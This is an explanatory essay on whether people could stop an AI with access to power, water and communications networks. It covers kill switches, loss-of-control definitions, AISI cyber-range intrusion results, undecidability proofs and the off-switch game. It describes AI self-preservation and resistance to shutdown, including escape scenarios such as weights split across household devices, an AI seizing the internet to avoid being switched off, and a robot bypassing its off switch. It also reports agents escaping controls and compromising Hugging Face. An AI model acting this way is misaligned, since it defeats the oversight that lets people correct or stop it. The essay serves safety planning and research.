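# Whether an AI with access to critical infrastructure could be stopped, and what international rules could prevent the need

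## What it would mean to stop an AI

Shutdown capability, which newspapers usually call a kill switch, is the tested technical means and the legal authority to slow, suspend or stop an AI system. The worry behind it is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by over 100 experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. AI is now moving into critical infrastructure, meaning the systems whose failure would endanger society, such as electricity, water, communications, finance and hospitals. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that a critical failure of an advanced model could widely disrupt essential services.

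The first practical question is whether people could notice and halt an advanced AI that acted against human interests while it had access to the networks that run power, water, communications and computing. The second is which worldwide rules on AI development could prevent that situation, and whether anyone could enforce them and check that they were being followed.

### What there is to switch off

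An AI model is a computer program that is trained rather than written line by line. The developer sets up a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units, and feeds it billions of examples. When the output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths are the model's weights. After training, the weights are a file of numbers, and for practical purposes that file is the model, because anyone who has it and enough hardware can run it.

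According to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. (People in the field call the chips, and the calculations that run on them, compute, and they count the calculations in floating-point operations, or FLOP.) The trained model is a file that costs little to copy, and running one copy takes a small fraction of the hardware used in training. Destroying one copy does not affect the others.

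On its own, a model only turns an input into an output, such as a paragraph of text. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, that let it act on computers and pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. An agent with a system administrator's password can do more or less what the administrator can do from a keyboard.

By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, more than any single machine could serve. Companies therefore run copies of the same model on many machines in many data centres, often owned by a cloud provider, and software sends each request to a free copy. If one data centre loses power, the others take over. Engineers chose this design to keep the service running through accidents, but it also means that cutting off one data centre does not stop the model. Axios' *The scramble to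 build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says there is "no single plug to pull". A developer could still halt every copy on the machines it controls, but that takes a procedure and someone with the authority to start it. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that experts are still considering what an emergency stop would entail and who would decide to use it.

### What counts as losing control

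Bengio and colleagues define loss of control scenarios as those in which one or more AIs "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". If an agent deletes a company's database and an engineer then switches the agent off, it has malfunctioned, perhaps badly, but this is not loss of control. Because the definition depends on how hard it is to regain control, asking whether a case is loss of control is nearly the same as asking whether people could still stop the AI.

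Other definitions draw the line elsewhere. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which could happen even if the system ran on one server that they could unplug. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it as the point at which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions in law and research, found no consensus, and proposed three degrees instead. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control is great damage that people can still contain, possibly at great cost. "Strict" loss of control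 is permanent and of the greatest severity, with human extinction as the example. The definition used by Bengio and colleagues roughly covers the last two. Stix and colleagues are concerned that if every mishap with an agent counts as loss of control, the term will raise false alarms and people will stop taking it seriously.

"Rogue AI" is a looser term. It means an AI system that acts outside human control in ways that neither its developer nor its users intended. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they escaped their intended controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. The term applies whether the system is easy or hard to stop, and whether or not it wants anything. Bengio and colleagues similarly define deception and evasion purely by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness.

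Control is also different from alignment, which means pursuing the goals the developer intended. Uuk and colleagues point out that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but that a misaligned one might too, given strong enough safety measures. A shutdown plan is one such measure, and it has to work when alignment has failed, because that is when someone needs it.

Loss of control need not have a single culprit. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates adversarial loss of control, in which an advanced AI works against its operators, from accidental loss of control, which results from the way systems interact. The accidental kind might resemble a stock-market flash crash, with many agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, competing for energy or money, and using up the supply before anyone steps in. It might also take years,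 as institutions hand decisions to AI and their staff forget how to make them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both control that people passively give up and control that an AI actively undermines under one heading.

A runaway interaction and an adversary call for different responses. A runaway interaction tends to end when something breaks the connection, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading in a falling market or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. An adversary adapts to the response, so the authorities have to keep each measure in place until they are sure it has worked. The two cases can be hard to tell apart during an emergency. Gruetzemacher describes deeply embedded systems whose combined behaviour resembles an attack even though none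 of them has a strategy, and concedes that the framework does not yet explain how to recognise the difference.

### The steps of stopping one

Cybersecurity teams already follow a standard sequence after an ordinary break-in, and Gruetzemacher adapts it to AI. With attribution as a step of its own, it runs as follows:

1. Detection: somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. Attribution: investigators establish who or what caused it. Criminals, a hostile state, a faulty update and a rogue AI could all take down a water utility's computers.
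3. Containment: responders stop the AI from acting or spreading further. It may still exist.
4. Neutralisation: they remove the threat for good, so that they can lift the containment.
5. Recovery: people repair what the AI damaged, and what the response damaged.

Most discussion of kill switches is about containment, but the steps around it may be harder. When the security company CrowdStrike announced a tool for shutting down rogue agents, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, a rival firm, objected in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is identifying the right agent in time, which is a problem of detection and attribution.

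Neutralisation fails if responders disconnect a network, wait, and reconnect it with a working copy of the AI still on it. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights across thousands of household devices and leaves behind a small program that scans the news. When the program finds signs that the authorities are relaxing, it reassembles the AI. Gruetzemacher admits that such an AI might run extremely slowly. A forgotten copy that starts up again with its machine would also be enough to make neutralisation fail. The only sure remedy Gruetzemacher names is to leave some or all of the containment in place indefinitely, perhaps until people have replaced the network and the computers on it.

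### What an AI depends on

Containment works by taking away something the AI needs. Gruetzemacher lists five such dependencies, roughly in order of how much collateral damage shutting each one down would cause, starting with the least: data centres, networks, robots, production, and power.

Data centres hold the chips that the AI's copies run on, networks connect the copies to each other and to whatever they act on, and power keeps all of it running. Production and robots matter over a longer period, because chips fail and new ones have to be made and installed. Human workers do most of that today, which probably gives people a slow way to stop an AI as well as the fast ones. According to Gruetzemacher, an AI needs all five to function at global scale, but some of them alone would be enough for it to survive in one place or region. Removing any one could therefore end its worldwide operation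 and still leave parts of it running locally.

People also depend on much of the infrastructure an AI needs to run. Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described an AI that takes over the internet to prevent its own shutdown. He said that switching off the internet would then cost tens of trillions of dollars, and that thousands or even millions of people might die as supply chains collapsed. Mint gives no calculation behind these figures, so they are best read as a guess at the order of magnitude. The argument requires only that stopping the AI would do enough harm to deter people from trying, even if the AI never made a threat.

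### Where the copies are

Whether people could stop an AI depends heavily on where its copies run, and three situations are worth keeping apart.

The simplest case is an AI that runs only on machines its developer owns or rents. The developer and any company it rents from can then stop the AI without anyone else's help. Gruetzemacher puts incidents that require disrupting at most one data centre in the mildest of three classes. The shutdown could still fail if nobody notices the problem, the company hesitates to cut off its customers, or the AI interferes.

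The developer's own switch does not reach copies of an AI that run elsewhere. A thief may have taken the weights, an agent may have copied them to a rented server, or the developer may have published them for anyone to download, as with open-weight models. NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* covers an interview in which Helen Toner, the former board member, said that an AI may run on computing power that other people control, outside the jurisdiction of the United States, or with nobody in charge. She thought kill switches would help to some extent, but not completely. Stopping an escaped AI also depends heavily on timing. Gruetzemacher describes a short window after the escape in which the AI is already independent but has no backup copies and still relies on machines that investigators can identify, though they would need help from whoever runs those machines.

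Lastly, copies may be running all over the world. Gruetzemacher describes two ways this could look. In one, fairly modest agents replicate across cloud servers and household devices until there are too many to root out. In the other, a highly capable AI has spread deep into infrastructure and prepared for countermeasures. In both cases, there is no owner who can be asked to shut the AI down. Cutting networks or power, with roughly the damage Russell describes, then becomes a last resort rather than unthinkable.

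An AI can also move from one of these situations to the next while officials are still working out which one they face. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

### Three views of the problem

One view is that stopping a rogue AI is ordinary security work. CrowdStrike sells its kill switch on that basis, and President Trump similarly said, according to Axios, that we "always have something to stop them". A second view, found in Somani and colleagues and in Gruetzemacher, is that people could stop one but are unprepared, because governments and companies share no definition of the emergency and have set no clear threshold for declaring it. A third view, which Gruetzemacher attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is that nobody could manage such an incident once the AI is capable enough.

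Part of this disagreement comes from people picturing different situations. CrowdStrike's tool terminates agents inside an organisation that has installed it, and may well do that reliably, but it cannot stop a copy running on a server elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, and there is real disagreement about whether people could stop that. Gruetzemacher replies that people do not have to outsmart such a system if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around, such as a manual shutdown at every large power plant that no software can bypass. That answers the objection only where somebody has built the safeguard, and only if the AI cannot persuade the operator not to use it.

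It is hard to tell from the published evidence how close AI has come to that level. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the outcome. Their evidence covers systems available up to mid-2025, and they warn that such assessments may systematically lag behind what the newest models can do.

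## How an AI could reach power, water and communications, and how these can be protected

Most of the computers at a water company do office work such as email, payroll and billing. A separate group, the industrial control systems, runs the pumps and valves. The trade calls these systems operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) in the office. Their basic part is the programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment on and off. Operators watch the plant and send commands from control-room screens, and engineers use workstations to change what the controllers do. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, assembled nearly 70 real OT devices for Locked Shields, a yearly NATO exercise in defending infrastructure.

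An AI on the internet would therefore usually have to get into the office network, and from there into the control network, before it could open a valve. The two networks are linked so that managers can see production figures, manufacturers can service their machines remotely, and on-call engineers can check faults from home. Sometimes the boundary between them is also in the wrong place. In iTnews' *ASD to critical infra*, Heidi Hutchison of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, says that systems the plant cannot run without may be in the office network.

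Old equipment can make infrastructure both easier and harder to attack. According to BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, infrastructure operators widely use control systems that were originally designed without security in mind. An intruder who reaches one may meet little resistance. But plants differ greatly, with machines of different makes and ages connected in ways that only the local staff fully understand. This variety probably protects better against an attack on a whole country than against an attack on one plant.

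Some safety devices work without a computer. A spring-loaded relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the software commands. Devices like this prevent an explosion, but they do not keep the water running. Some newer safety systems are also computers. Staff can operate many switches and valves by hand, if enough people know how and can get to the site.

Communications networks have no equivalent of turning a valve by hand, because a router or modern telephone exchange is itself a computer and its operators manage it over a network. A failure in communications or power also spreads to other services. techUK's *Government sets out ambitions for security and resilience* notes that a power outage can now grow to affect electronic payments, telecoms and water.

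Human attackers have been trying these routes for years. Hutchison says campaigns by the hacking groups Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon showed a clear intent to gain access to critical systems in preparation for disrupting them. The SANS Institute reports that pro-Russian hackers tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden in spring 2025.

### Access that operators grant

An operator may have connected an AI to its systems on purpose, so the AI may not need to break in. In December 2025 the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies published joint principles for putting AI into operational technology. Rob Demain, head of the security company e2e-assure, said adoption was still limited, according to Rowe's *Principles for AI use in OT*. Operators were mostly using AI to predict when machines would need maintenance, spot odd readings and tune processes, and some were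 piloting chatbot-style assistants for engineers. By the following autumn the US National Security Agency said AI was increasingly being integrated into these systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

How much this matters depends on what the operator lets the model do. A model that only receives sensor data and predicts pump failures cannot control any equipment, provided that data flows only one way, which hardware can enforce. A model that recommends actions to a person has more influence than its permissions suggest. Demain warned that staff may skip safety procedures when an AI's recommendation overrides a manual check, and an operator who approves every suggestion has in practice given the model control. An agent that can send commands itself can control equipment without a person's approval.

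Operators do not seem well prepared for that last case. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The US Department of Energy has a testbed, called Mjölnir, where utilities and their suppliers can see how a model behaves under attack and compare it with others before deciding where to connect it. This is useful for testing a model against outside manipulation, but it would not necessarily reveal a model that behaves well during the test and differently afterwards.

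Defenders have one advantage when access has been granted, because somebody knows it exists and can revoke it. With an intruder, investigators may first have to find the route into the network.

### Access that an AI gains by intrusion

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, produces the most useful public measurements of how well AI can break into computer networks. Its staff build cyber ranges, simulated networks with machines, accounts and weaknesses, then give an AI agent a goal and let it work on its own.

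One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this model, developed by Anthropic, was the first to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

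A second range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant here. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office-IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to interfere with the controls. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

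Both networks were small, with nobody monitoring them and no defensive software running. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Such a test measures whether an AI can move through an undefended network once it is inside. It cannot show whether the AI would break in from outside, or how far it would get before someone noticed and cut the connection. AISI therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

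AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes as a simulated research company whose network has separate corporate, management and research sections, modern access controls and automatic protection on its machines. AISI did not plant a route through it. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had got through. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

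These results also need a good deal of qualification, because OpenAI's safeguards were off and there was still no security team, human or AI. AISI had disabled one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and a set-up mistake let the models start further inside the network than the researchers intended, though without a password. Zero Energy is also an IT network, so the 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower is still the more relevant figure for control systems. A model that can take over a research company's office computers may not be able to run a power station's turbines. However, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because a larger budget or better tools could improve on them.

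Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a moderate conclusion, which seems about right. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

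Other evidence suggests that models are improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives a 100% success rate on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required avoiding detection, the two models were almost level, at 52% and 51%. Earlier in the year, the NCSC had described attacks by the models then available as noisy and fairly easy to detect, a remark that *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests models on several simulated networks, likewise found that they left warning signals when faced with defences. So a security team probably still makes a large difference, but a small water utility may not have one, or may have nobody on duty overnight.

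Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This need not contradict Zero Energy, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and AISI's network lacked protections that a careful company would have.

These capabilities will not stay with a few developers for long. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models. Haigh now cites a lag of 4 to 6 months and expects open models to have cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. After that, an AI attacking a utility could well be a copy that its developer cannot shut down.

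### When switching off the AI does harm

An operator that uses an AI in its daily work may become unable to cope without it. For example, a hospital might use a model to assign beds, check prescriptions and schedule its operating theatres. In the first month, the staff could return to the old way in an afternoon. A few years later, the hospital may have cut the posts and discarded the paper forms, and the newer nurses may never have done the work by hand. If the developer then has to shut the model down because it is misbehaving elsewhere, the shutdown also harms the hospital's patients.

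Whoever decides whether to shut the AI down has to weigh the certain, immediate harm of a shutdown against the uncertain harm of leaving it running. Most people would want to wait for more evidence. The delay is worse when many organisations use the same model, because a shutdown would disrupt hospitals, banks and the grid at the same time, and they could not cover for one another. This can happen even if the AI is not hostile. If people cannot collectively decide to switch their AI systems off, Gruetzemacher counts that as accidental loss of control.

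A backup model from another developer would help if only one model had gone wrong, but it would not help much if both had the same flaw or if the problem was the access to the controls, which the replacement would also need.

ASD's advice to infrastructure operators, written mainly with hostile states in mind, contains a better test. ASD advises them to sort the systems that connect to their control equipment into "vital" and "business", depending on whether water or power would keep running without them. It also sets a target of being able to run essential services for three months with no connection to the office network or the internet. ASD chose that length deliberately. Hutchison told iTnews that a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two with little trouble, but that three months would hurt. An operator could apply the same test to each AI service it uses, then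 check the answer by switching the service off for a day and later for a week.

People will probably have many chances to practise working without AI. Jackson, who works at the research institute RAND, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another and have little slack. AI agents make such systems faster and more complicated, so Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life. Most would not involve a rogue AI, but each would force somebody to work without the model for a while.

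### Protection that does not depend on outsmarting the AI

In ordinary cybersecurity, defenders fix the weaknesses they know about while attackers look for others, and a more intelligent attacker finds more. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise their 2025 work at RAND on the physical and mathematical limits that Gruetzemacher relies on in his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. They hypothesise that engineers could build reliable safeguards on these limits.

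In the worked example, two people, Alice and Bob, want to exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. They add a layer of protection each time AIvan is assumed to be more capable. If AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. Later layers are metal shielding that blocks stray radio signals and codes designed to withstand quantum computers. If AIvan can invent new physics, they use the one-time pad.

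In the simplest one-time pad, Alice wants to send Bob either "open" or "shut", and they have privately shared the result of one coin toss. If it was heads, she sends the true word, and if it was tails, she sends the opposite. Suppose AIvan intercepts "open". Because heads and tails were equally likely, the probability of each message is exactly what it was before he listened. A longer message needs a fresh toss for every binary digit. As long as the tosses are truly random, secret and never reused, AIvan can learn nothing about the message from the intercepted text, however intelligent he is.

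The proof covers the message but not the people who hold the key, and an AI might persuade or deceive them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that each attempt might expose the AI. They also suggest requiring several people to authorise an action, or splitting a secret so that no one person holds all of it. If an AI had a one in ten chance of persuading each of three people, and they decided independently, it would have a one in a thousand chance of persuading them all. But they might well not decide independently, since one convincing fake emergency could deceive all three. The low odds therefore depend on arrangements that keep their decisions separate.

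The same reasoning applies to a power station. Gruetzemacher recommends hardware that enforces cryptographic authorisation for autonomous systems. In a plant, this could mean that a controller rejects a dangerous command unless it comes with a code from an offline device that a person keeps. An AI that had taken over the network could block an authorised command but would find it extremely hard to forge one. To know what is happening in the plant, the person with the device would also need some gauges that do not report through the same network.

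An operator needs copies of its software and settings on media that are normally disconnected, because an intruder with an administrator's rights could otherwise destroy the backups along with the originals. It also needs to test restoring from them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's advice includes testing backups, practising incident response, being able to isolate compromised systems while critical services continue, and taking old systems offline if nobody can monitor or update them properly. ASD wants operators to cut their links in stages, ending with full disconnection. That last stage requires working local controls, printed procedures, and enough trained people to staff sites that normally run unattended.

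### Whether there is time

An obvious objection to these protections is that they take years to put in place, while AI advances faster. According to techUK, the British government's 2026 strategy for the energy sector schedules a threat-detection pilot for 2027–28, an exercise for chief executives by the end of 2028, and the full improvement in the resilience of smaller, distributed generators by 2030. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. The UK's AI minister said he had not expected this until the following year.

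Hardening is also bound to be incomplete. Human programmers wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and it reached machines that had no connection to the internet. An AI that finds the grid well protected could turn to something people overlooked, and a superintelligence might find a route that no human could have foreseen.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want defences that force an attacker to spend more time and effort and make it more likely that someone notices, though they do not claim to make systems invulnerable. By that standard, partial protection is worth having, and some of it can be put in place quickly. Replacing thousands of old controllers may take until 2030, but within months an operator can list its outside connections, remove those it does not need and run a day's drill on manual control. Haigh thinks the necessary tools and standards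 already exist and that only the urgency is new. Much of the work would be worth the expense even if no AI ever went rogue, since it also protects against criminals, hostile states and faulty updates. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls such investments "no regret".

Gruetzemacher also argues that preparation helps even if the AI gets in, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. A country with food and medicine in reserve, spare power capacity and utilities that can run by hand can therefore act sooner, on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher adds that this might deter an AI from attempting a takeover at all, which is more speculative because it assumes the AI weighs its chances in that way. The effect on leaders doesn't depend on that assumption, but the preparations must be in place beforehand, and many of them will not be for several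 years under the British strategy's timetable.

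## Whether theory can tell us in advance that an AI will be safe or will accept shutdown

Before connecting an AI to a power grid, an operator would ideally have a proof that it will never do harm. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021, first circulated in 2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no general method can supply such proofs. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release about the work, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond what they proved. Their proof is short and, given its assumptions, correct, and it rests on a result from the 1930s called the halting problem.

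### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts up from 1 will finish if it is told to stop at 100, but not if it is told to stop at a negative number. It would be useful to have a program that could tell whether any other program will finish, if only to catch software that is going to freeze.

Running a program cannot show that it will never stop, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. Reading the code may not settle the question either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program, only a few lines long, that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. (It continues past 10, for instance, because 10 is 3 + 7.) Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have been unable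 to prove or refute it since the 18th century, so nobody knows whether the program ever stops.

Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever. Suppose one could, and call it Predictor. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's code, runs Predictor to check whether that program would stop if given its own code as input, and then does the opposite.

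When Contrary is given its own code, it runs forever if Predictor outputs "stops", and it stops if Predictor outputs "runs forever". Predictor is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that someone has written a perfect safety checker, which takes any program and its input and correctly reports whether running it would harm people. We can see why this is impossible by building a new program around the Goldbach program. The new program first runs the Goldbach search, sealed off from the world so that the search itself can't hurt anyone. If the search finishes, the new program opens the floodgates of a dam above a town.

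The new program does harm if and only if the search stops, so a programmer could learn from the checker's verdict whether the search stops. The programmer could replace the search with any other program, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed no program can do.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. The ability to run any program does not seem far-fetched. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that a language model alone does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text, but a model with external memory can in principle carry out any computation. Many of today's AI agents have such memory, so the argument can apply to AI that is not superintelligent.

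The proof also makes the checker's task much easier by treating harm as a single labelled command, such as opening the floodgates. In reality, whether an email does harm may depend on who reads it and what they do next, and nobody knows how to define that as a precise property of a program. The lack of a definition is probably a bigger obstacle in practice than the halting problem.

### What the proof leaves open

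No checker can be right about every program, but people can still check particular programs, such as the one that counts to 100. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling, where programmers use formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program does what it should.

A checker could also be cautious and reject everything it cannot prove safe. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that such rejections are unavoidable even for a rule as simple as "never perform this forbidden action". Watching a program for long enough will reveal any violation, though perhaps too late to prevent the damage, but no method can clear every program that obeys the rule. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorem,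 that an AI could be safe without its safety being provable. Caution therefore means giving up some useful programs, which an operator may be willing to do.

The size of that drawback depends on the programs being checked. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the checker rather than from typical ones. That is less reassuring if the programmer is an AI with a reason to get something past the checker, but the checker can still reject any program it cannot verify.

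A time limit removes the logical impossibility, since a checker can simulate the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle also proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for essentially the whole of that time. Forecasting a year of an AI's behaviour might then take about a year of computing, which makes it possible in principle but of little use to an operator. The simulation would also have to include the people and machines the AI would deal with.

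*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests restricting the design instead, by building an AI entirely from operations already proved safe and making sure that it always stops after a finite number of steps. Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted designs, arguing that an AI limited in this way could not help with problems like epidemics and climate change. This judgement about usefulness may be right, but it is not part of the theorem.

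Engineers can also leave the AI as it is and restrict the equipment around it. For example, a small program between the AI and the dam could block any command to open the gates beyond a fixed limit. An engineer could verify that the program works for every command the AI might send, without understanding the AI. Like the spring-loaded relief valve, the program protects only against dangers that somebody anticipated.

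Most importantly for shutdown, the theorem does not show that a kill switch would fail, because it is about predicting harm, not stopping a machine. Alfonseca and colleagues call an AI "containable" if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. Cutting the power to a data centre blocks the AI without predicting anything, and it fails their definition only because it also blocks the AI when it is doing something useful.

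The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk similarly said in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not preclude practical work on making future systems safe. Alfonseca and colleagues partly concede this, since people use their phones every day without a proof that no app will set off a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. A regulator who asks for a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, is asking for evidence that can justify such confidence. Getting that evidence does not require a perfect checker.

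### Why an AI might avoid shutdown

If nobody can prove that a general-purpose AI will never do harm, a developer might hope for the narrower guarantee that it will let people switch it off, which would make mistakes easier to correct.

An AI might not accept shutdown by default, because being switched off would usually stop it from achieving its goal. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. Even with no fear of death, a robot that is good enough at planning can work out that it is more likely to succeed if it keeps itself running. Self-preservation is similarly useful for curing a disease, winning at chess and almost any other goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

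Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument also has to assume that the AI gives little weight to what people want. He thinks its supporters have not established that assumption. An AI may have many goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, resisting shutdown could hinder its goals more than it advances them. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so an AI that pursued them would have a reason to stop if carrying on would cause one.

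Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley showed that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will act to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers to do. His dog, for example, would prefer to eat something disgusting it found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. For an AI, a request to shut down is also evidence that something has gone wrong.

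### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when that evidence would be enough. In their game, a robot is trying to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot has an action in mind. It can act at once without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

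Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Being off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so switching itself off would be better. If it waits for the person to decide, and the person can tell good actions from bad ones, the person will allow the action in the 60% of cases where it is good and prevent it in the rest. This raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 = 6, which gives the robot a reason not to disable its off switch.

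Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, and the person makes the wrong decision 30% of the time.

| The robot's choice | 60% sure, person never errs | 95% sure, person errs 30% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 6 | 6.35 |

Acting at once is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Waiting is worth only 6.35, because the person will often block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. The robot therefore estimates that bypassing the switch is better for the person.

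The robot bypasses the switch only if it is confident and the person sometimes errs. If the robot is 95% sure but the person never errs, waiting is worth 9.5 and the robot waits. If the person errs 30% of the time but the robot is only 60% sure, waiting is worth 1.8, which still beats the alternatives. At 95% confidence, the robot waits only if the person errs less than about 9.5% of the time, and at 99%, that limit falls to about 2%. A robot that is completely certain will bypass the switch if it expects any relevant error.

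This is not always a defect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a very capable AI might regard the staff of a power station in much the same way, and it might be wrong about a critical decision even if it is right about most others.

Later work adds more conditions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI that learns its goals from people will accept shutdown under four conditions. Two of these are that nobody asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows everything the person has observed. A false alarm at a water plant would break the first. *The Veto Variable* (2026)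 notes that if an AI can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. If it starts with mistaken beliefs about people's values or judgement, it may never defer to them.

The game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the person. People who want to switch an AI off may doubt that it is trying to serve them.

Thornley and others have tried training an AI to have no preference about how long it runs. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) came close to this with simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. Such an agent chooses more or less at random between a short run and a long one, even when it could do much more good with the extra time. Thorstad considers this a lot to give up to solve a problem whose size is still unclear. That loss might be acceptable for an AI that controls a power station,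 where a reliable stop is worth some lost performance.

### What models do when told to stop

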